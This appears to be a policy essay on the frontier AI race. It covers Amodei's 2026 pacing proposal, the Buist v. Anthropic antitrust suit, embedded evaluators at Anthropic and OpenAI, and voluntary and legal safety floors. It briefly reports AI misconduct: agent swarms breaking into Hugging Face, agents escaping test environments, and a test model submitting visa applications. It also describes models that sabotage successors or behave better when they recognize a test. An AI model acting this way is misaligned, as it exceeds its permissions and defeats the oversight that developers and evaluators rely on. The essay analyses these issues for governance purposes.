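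Competition also does more for a company's customers than for everyone else. Being able to switch labs doesn't protect people from an AI disaster that would harm them whichever lab caused it. In the two-laboratory example, competition raises the risk of disaster from 5% to 25%. A race could also end with one winner so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, which would concentrate power more than a temporary delay would.

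The claim is therefore convincing against a merger or a permanent cartel, but much less so against a six-month delay by companies that remain independent. Such a delay could even help challengers, who can keep working while the leaders wait. It would protect the leaders from competition only if something else held the challengers back, such as regulation they couldn't afford to comply with or the kind of boycott the bill leaves open.

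Congress could meet part of this objection by extending the ban on boycotts to the second part of the bill, limiting how long a delay can last and requiring the companies to publish a summary of their notice. But the freer outsiders are to carry on, the less a delay among the leaders slows the race. Congress would have to set limits for everyone to bind the outsiders too. One of the Chamber's respondents also preferred regulation to an exemption, but on the grounds that the major developers have already shown they lack the incentive to keep frontier AI safe.

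## The joint slowdown proposed in September 2026 and the lawsuit against it

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, although Congress had not passed an antitrust exemption. Six days later, four customers of the companies sued.

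### How the proposal came about

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. None of them appears to have made a matching promise, and nobody had a good way to check whether a company had slowed down.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the lack of tools for slowing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It says each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

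The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down later, but they did not promise to slow down or say who would decide to use that option.

The statement is still useful evidence about the race, because formal models assume that labs feel trapped by their rivals, and here more than a thousand insiders described that trap themselves. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

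Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

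He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behavior, so labs can now study it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This depends on how labs use the time, since a lab could spend it preparing to move faster once the delay ends.

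His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, lasting and employee-like access to the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

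Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to make other frontier companies take it too. The second step needs the rivals' agreement.

### What each company promised

The replies came quickly. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, gives the fullest account of them, based on the complaint that the customers filed:

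| Who replied | What he said | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | The first step, embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay showed the right path forward and fitted the standards body he had proposed in July | Nothing specific |

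None of these replies contains a speed limit or a date for agreeing on one. The only firm promises, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were to give outsiders access, which a company could do without slowing down.

Altman went somewhat further two days later, saying that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

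### Why the evaluators come first

A lab can easily fake a slowdown by publicly postponing a release while training its next model at full speed, which rivals can't see. The threat that rivals will speed up in response deters cheating only if they can detect it. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

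Outside testers have often seen only a finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, explains why this isn't enough. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging its successor. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which a test of the model alone can't show. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. According to Apollo, testing the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

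An evaluator could also help with a problem in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where rivals take more risk when they know how close the race is. In principle, the evaluator could report that a lab is keeping to its limits without revealing how strong its AI models are. The rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

### The race to the top and the leader's advantage

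Anthropic's theory is that competition can improve safety as well as erode it. In a "race to the top", a company adopts a safer practice, benefits from it, and pushes its rivals to follow. Amodei (2026) gives hiring as an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

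Better recruits, loyal customers and good publicity would change the payoffs in the two-laboratory example if they were together worth more than 10.5 to a careful lab. They are probably not worth that much when the prize is a lead in AGI. The theory probably works best for practices that barely slow a lab down.

Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators the same day looks like a success for the theory. But Amodei admits to "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence to pull the others up but also speeds up the whole field by leading. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and draws its rivals into both. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even the safest practices in the industry are far from adequate.

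Others suspect that the proposal serves Anthropic's business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Aidan Gomez's objection that a few aligned companies would write the rules for everyone else also applies here.

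Whether the leading lab gains depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B. If both halve their speed, B needs 12 months to reach A's present level, so A keeps the better product for twice as long. If instead both agree to stop at A's present level until they have better safeguards, B catches up in six months and A loses its lead. A limit on the rate of progress, as in Amodei's second step, is closer to the first case.

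Even then, a leader gives something up. If AI is speeding up AI research, a leader that races might widen its lead until nobody can catch it, and a rate limit takes away much of that chance. Amodei openly says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Racers won't agree to a measure against the race unless it leaves them better off, so Anthropic's interest in the plan doesn't make the plan bad, though it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the terms.

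### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country, and they ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

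Their single claim is that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would limit both output and quality.

The plaintiffs say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas price-fixing cases usually center on secret meetings. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint takes every fact from executives' public statements or press reports and contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

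The plaintiffs rely most on the companies' own statements about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". No agency issued one. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait, and Lehane confirmed the talks the next day. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

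This makes a company's request for permission evidence against it. But the request may be innocent. The company might believe that some discussions need a waiver, hold only the ones that don't, and ask for permission to hold the rest.

The plaintiffs also describe less public contacts. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the July statement, and the plaintiffs say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then. If a court lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the group's emails and notes. That prospect alone may make company lawyers more cautious about such meetings.

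The plaintiffs argue that subscribers are harmed even though they haven't paid a higher price. They say a subscription buys ongoing improvements as well as today's model, so a customer who pays the same for slower improvement is overpaying. They call this overpayment a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

If ten million subscribers each overpaid by just $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. But the overcharge would be hard to calculate, because it depends on how good the models would have been without the agreement, and experts disagree even about how good models will be in six months.

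The plaintiffs concede that they can't show this harm yet. They date the agreement to September, and models take months to develop, so the products on sale had not changed when they sued. But they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models, and that an injunction is meant to stop such harm before it grows.

Plaintiffs in a case like this have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel statements by competitors are not enough. Musk's "Dario is right" could mean that he accepted an offer, or only that he liked an essay. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest because, in Levine's account, the July signatories and the talks that Lehane confirmed connect only the other three companies.

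The July statement also gives weak support to a conspiracy claim, because its signatories asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. A company does not break the law by deciding on its own to admit evaluators. The plaintiffs' strongest evidence is Amodei's call for "industry-wide coordination" on limits to progress, followed by confirmation that rivals were already in talks. Those talks could have been about tests and incident reports, which antitrust law treats much more leniently than a limit on the speed of development.

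The companies probably can't win by proving that the danger is real. After *Professional Engineers*, a court would be unlikely to weigh safety against lost competition, and Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of faking their concern. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. His clients object to the companies acting without regulation or an exemption from Congress, not to their asking for either.

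The vagueness of the September promises helps the defendants, because precise terms would have made an agreement much easier to prove.

No court appears to have ruled on the merits by early December. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled a first case conference for December 23. The court had not certified a class by early October.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

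Anthropic acted on its promise within about five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

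METR published its first results from this access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR was also able to publish a finding that is inconvenient for Anthropic, that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

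The second publication shows how hard it will be to verify pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would have to measure. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

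That is a sensible reason in a race, but it also means rivals have to take METR's word on the question where they have most reason to be suspicious. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an evaluator who has seen everything may be unable to give rivals a clear answer.

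In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that it was not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas bank supervisors' authority comes from law.

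The staffing objection seems strong, because six people are few for a company that runs a large share of the world's frontier research. The lack of authority matters less if the evaluators' job is to inform rivals. If Anthropic expelled METR, its rivals would notice and could assume the worst, although they would no longer know what Anthropic was doing. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because OpenAI or Google would have to rely on METR's judgment about a competitor.

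OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examines in detail. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
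| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers |
| Subject | Risks, including AI that speeds up AI research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them |
| Redactions | Anthropic may remove non-public information, and METR may say that it did | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

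METR's work at OpenAI starts with a single training run, the company's largest so far in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the four assessors are good choices, but he thinks the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised on September 12. OpenAI didn't mention that promise. It described the arrangement as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators. This is mixed evidence for a race to the top, because OpenAI followed Anthropic's example only in part.

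OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. They may well make its models safer, but Anthropic couldn't use them to check whether OpenAI had slowed down. A conditional promise needs checks on both sides, and so far only Anthropic appears to have let an evaluator publish an assessment of anything close to its pace of development.

### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from talking to its staff. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

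A dispute in October makes this rule more important. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Korbak reported being told that the problem was communicating with METR in the wrong way, and replied that talking to METR was the job. All three dispute OpenAI's account. The company says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

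Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information passed to METR. But OpenAI's remaining employees may now hesitate to volunteer information to evaluators. If they hold back, evaluators will see the files OpenAI selects and miss what worried employees would have told them to look for.

### Voluntary steps and partial pauses

Amodei's second essay, of November 30, outlines possible legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hopes to formalize them over time. Until it does, the company can reverse them whenever a rival gets too close. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

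Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The pause came two weeks after the pledges, but OpenAI may well have paused without them, since the trigger was an accident and the company had paused once before.

OpenAI also reportedly decided not to release one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in public use by late November. Skipping a version doesn't necessarily show restraint, because it delays customers' access but need not slow the research behind the next one.

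The clearest joint action by two rivals concerns cryptography. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found weaknesses. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The two companies can evidently coordinate quickly when a danger is specific and the government is involved, but these measures did not slow the development of their models.

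### Whether the pace changed

By December 5, twelve weeks after Amodei's essay, there was no visible slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both had new frontier models in public use. In October, OpenAI had also posted hundreds of mathematics papers written by a model it had not released, which shows that releases are a poor guide to what a lab can do internally.

Measurements of capability don't show a break in the trend either, though few of them cover the right period. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research, compared with human experts, and found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The results came out in October, too early to reflect any change in training after the pledges. Mowshowitz mentions more promising evidence from OpenAI, which has released data over time on its models' perplexity,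 a measure of how well they predict text. If every lab regularly published such figures, a change of speed would be much easier to spot.

Twelve weeks, about one doubling on the TasteVal measure, is too short to establish a new trend. The models released in the autumn were probably well into development before September. If the companies did change their plans that month, the effect would show mainly in 2027.

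Even then, the slowdown could be hard to recognize. Amodei expects that under pacing "progress will still seem fast". Suppose a capability that used to double every three months would, without restraint, start to double every two. If the labs hold it to three, it grows fourfold in six months instead of eightfold. That is a large slowdown, but an outsider sees the old trend continue. Outsiders could also mistake a lab's shortage of chips or ideas for restraint, and its executives could take credit for the slower progress.

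An embedded evaluator could tell these cases apart by comparing what a lab planned with what it did. If METR reported that Anthropic had been ready to start a training run in October but waited until January to finish its safety work, that would be good evidence of pacing. No evaluator appears to have published such evidence. The pledges have so far changed who can look inside two of the companies, but there is no good evidence that they have affected the pace of any of the four.

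## Voluntary safety floors, from the 2023 commitments to the 2026 White House accord

A limit on speed is hard to define and check, and none of the September pledges contained one. Developers have been more willing to promise a safety floor, which lets them keep competing. Companies have made three sets of voluntary safety promises to governments: a list of commitments to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026.

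### How a floor can hold without a law

Suppose haste in the two-laboratory example means testing a new model for two weeks instead of eight. If both labs promise to test for eight weeks and keep the promise, neither falls behind the other, because both spend the same extra six weeks on testing.

Each lab could still gain 10.5 by quietly going back to two weeks. No court would stop it, so something else has to deter a breach. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, recruits and the goodwill of officials who could regulate it. In the example, these losses must exceed 10.5 if outsiders are certain to notice the breach, and 42 if they would notice only one breach in four.

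The labs also have to mean the same thing by the promise. If lab A hires an outside team for eight weeks and lab B runs an internal checklist for an afternoon, both can claim to have "tested" their models, but lab B still saves time by testing less.

The floor also has to cover every serious rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead of the runner-up. If the runner-up hasn't signed, the leader has as much reason to hurry as before, even if many weaker labs have signed.

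### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company committed to:

- test its models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both its own staff and outsiders
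- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run)
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and images
- publish what its models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

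The testing commitment most resembles the shortcut in the example, because thorough testing takes time before a release. But the companies set no minimum length for testing and named no result that would keep a model off the market. Most of the other commitments would hardly slow a company down.

The July version also left a gap because it applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company a few months behind could release a model that merely matched the leader's, and the commitments would not apply, even though the runner-up's haste is what puts pressure on the leader. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

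Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept these promises, and only the commitment on public reporting called for the companies to say what they had done.

### How well the companies kept the 2023 commitments

The most thorough check came two years later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, using wording from the commitments themselves. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for every indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

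The average company scored 53%:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The top six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which is moderately encouraging for the safety floor because they include most of the US developers near the frontier. Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI, had not signed.

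The scores are probably somewhat generous. Half of the 16 companies don't make models that generate audio or images, but Wang and colleagues gave them full marks on the four indicators for tracing such content, which are worth 13 percentage points. Every company got a point for having a forum to share information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

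On the other hand, a low score may only mean that a company disclosed little. This matters most for the security of model weights, the commitment with the worst results. Eleven companies scored zero on it and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) A company has a strong commercial interest in guarding its weights and good reasons not to publish how it does so.

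For a safety floor, though, failing to disclose whether a commitment has been kept is nearly as bad as breaking it. A lab that gives up a shortcut because it trusts its rivals to do the same needs some evidence that they have, and public evidence is often all it can get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on model-weight security, so labs can evidently disclose something about it without helping thieves.

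Breaking a commitment also seems to have few consequences when many companies do it. A journalist could embarrass a single company that ignored a promise to the White House, but no company stands out when 11 of 16 show no evidence of keeping it.

Companies did best on commitments to do what they already wanted to do. For example, all 16 publish their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk on the list. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, well above those that joined later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

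If so, the study provides little evidence about whether the promises changed anything, because it measures what companies did and can't show what they would have done without signing. An earlier article in *MIT Technology Review* by Heikkilä (2024), based on answers from six of the first seven companies, found a similar pattern, with progress on testing and watermarking but much less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

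### Seoul, and floors that companies write for themselves

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 shifted the emphasis from a common list of promises to safety frameworks that each company writes for itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks as the core component of the commitments. A framework typically sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them.

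A written framework can be far more specific than a promise to "advance AI safety research", so outsiders have something definite to hold the company to. But it also lets each company set its own safety floor. Two labs can both keep their word while one adds safeguards much later than the other, which puts the more cautious lab at a competitive disadvantage.

One answer to this problem is an escape clause, which lets a company relax its own rules if a rival goes ahead without equal safeguards. Some frameworks, including OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, have one.

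There is a reasonable case for such a clause. It resembles the conditional promise in the two-laboratory example, because a rival no longer gains from rushing if it expects others to rush in response.

A company can also argue that its own restraint achieves little once a rival has released a dangerous system. This is fairly convincing for some kinds of misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains less from a second. The argument is weak for loss of control, because each badly controlled system adds its own chance of disaster. In the example, the first lab's haste raises the risk from 5% to 15%, and the second lab's haste raises it by the same amount, to 25%.

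With more than two labs, the clause can also spread weaker safeguards from one lab to the next. Suppose lab C releases a model with weak safeguards, and B invokes its clause and relaxes its rules to match. A might have ignored C, which was far behind, but B is a close rival, so A relaxes its rules too. The safety floor for all three labs has then dropped to C's level.

The danger grows with the number of labs. If each of six labs has an independent 10% chance of cutting its safeguards in a given year, and the others follow whenever one does, there is a 47% chance that all six will have weaker safeguards by the end of the year. With two labs, the chance is 19%.

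The chain can start with a mistake. A lab usually sees a rival's released product but not the safeguards behind it, so B might wrongly conclude that C has been careless. When B then relaxes its own rules, A is reacting to a real change. B also makes this judgment itself, and faces the same temptation OpenAI would face under its assist clause.

A better clause would require the company to publish its evidence before relaxing any safeguard, to relax only the one its rival had dropped, and to restore it once the rival did. This would do less to spread haste from one lab to another, while still protecting a careful lab from being the only careful one. The clause can also deter a rival only if the rival knows in advance how it works, so vague wording weakens the best argument for having one.

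### Voluntary government tests before release

A government can make a safety floor easier to trust by testing every company's models itself. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that took a step toward such testing. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, the order provides for classified benchmarks for AI models and sets up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The order also calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models. Anthropic and Microsoft welcomed the order.

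A review that takes the same time for everyone doesn't change the order of the race. If lab A is two months ahead of lab B and both wait 30 days, A is still two months ahead. If only A submits its model, its lead in the market falls to about one month. A voluntary review therefore works as a floor only if nearly every close competitor takes part, and a company that skips it will gain most when the others comply.

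Classified tests prevent a company from training its model on the questions, and keep secret any questions that may reveal how to do harm. But rivals don't know what the government tested or how strictly, so they have to trust officials, as they would an embedded evaluator.

The administration kept its rules for frontier models private, along with the test questions. In August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Their complaint has some merit, since a company can't follow a safety floor without being allowed to read it. In September a coalition of groups asked for the administration's framework to be made public. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*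 (2026), argues that Congress needs full access to the framework while it considers turning such safeguards into law.

### The accord of September 29

The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei proposed slowing down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (called xAI or SpaceX in many reports) signed it. "Super intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, so the accord isn't limited to future systems that surpass humans.

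The text fills about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
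2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator**, independent of the company, assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The line about hacking follows incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments.

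The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories acknowledged only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

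The accord and the commitments of 2023 compare as follows:

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| When the safeguards apply | Mainly before and after release | During training and deployment |
| Who checks | Nobody | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Who learns the results | The public, if the company publishes them | The board committee |
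| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 version by covering training as well as deployment and by giving particular people the job of looking for failures. In 2023, a company could neglect a commitment without anyone, even its own directors, noticing.

The 2026 accord adds SpaceXAI, which matters more for the race than losing Adobe or Salesforce. But Amazon and Microsoft also signed in 2023 and not in 2026. No Chinese developer has signed either document, so the accord doesn't reassure a US lab that fears a Chinese competitor.

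The six companies share only the outline of their requirements. All six must have an outside auditor, but nothing specifies how long the auditor stays or what it may see. Apollo Research's four-month arrangement at OpenAI and METR's open-ended one at Anthropic probably both satisfy the third layer, although METR's requires much more of the company.

None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem, either. In the example, a lab gains by releasing sooner. Even a lab with excellent auditors could do that if its directors accepted the risk, and they would know that rival boards faced the same temptation.

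Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the accord does not require more, calling it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). When every company must consent to a safety floor, it tends to settle at the level the least willing company accepts. Getting six rivals to agree was still an achievement, since they differ widely on how dangerous AI is.

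Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the work as finished. If officials take Sacks's view, the accord could make a binding floor less likely, because companies can cite it against any proposed law.

### From signatures to deadlines

The accord named no dates, so at first nobody could have broken it. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force took up the work. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group formally adopted its charter in mid-October.

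The task force's first action responded to an incident at Anthropic. A model in testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

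Incident reports help with detection only after something has gone wrong. A lab that cuts its testing in half and is lucky has no incident to report. Reporting can also punish the wrong company, since a lab that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't look.

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them:

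| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

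These dates make the accord much easier to check than it was. By New Year's Day, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has announced a roadmap, and a reporter can ask who its auditor is. A company that misses the date while five rivals meet it will stand out, and a voluntary floor relies on that kind of embarrassment.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they need to do little more to meet the deadline for hiring an auditor. The deadline will be a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Companies can also easily form a team and hold a meeting without becoming any more careful.

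The harder commitments are less strictly defined. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", so there could be six different minimums at the end of January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the board committee's first meeting, which is hardly enough time to examine how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models, so the committee may have little to review except the company's own account.

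The six companies agreed in September to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and those meetings could replace their six separate safety minimums with a shared one. The meetings could also raise antitrust questions, since four of the six signed the accord 11 days after subscribers sued them for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

The companies have some political protection from an FTC lawsuit. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had been so suspicious of their request for an exemption, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting on December 3. It would be awkward for his agency to sue them over standards the task force had encouraged, but that would not deter states or private plaintiffs from suing.

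## Safety floors set by law

The six companies in the White House accord signed voluntarily, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. A law binds even developers that would never have signed, and a legislature can set penalties for violations. Obeying a law also carries little of the antitrust risk of a joint promise.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the two-laboratory example, haste gains a lab 10.5. To deter it, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed that amount:

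| Chance that the regulator catches a hasty lab | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| Certain | 10.5 |
| One in two | 21 |
| One in ten | 105 |

If the chance of detection is one in ten, a fine has to exceed the prize of 100 to deter haste, and a company might go bankrupt before paying it. Doubling the chance of detection works as well as doubling the fine, and is more practical when fines are that large.

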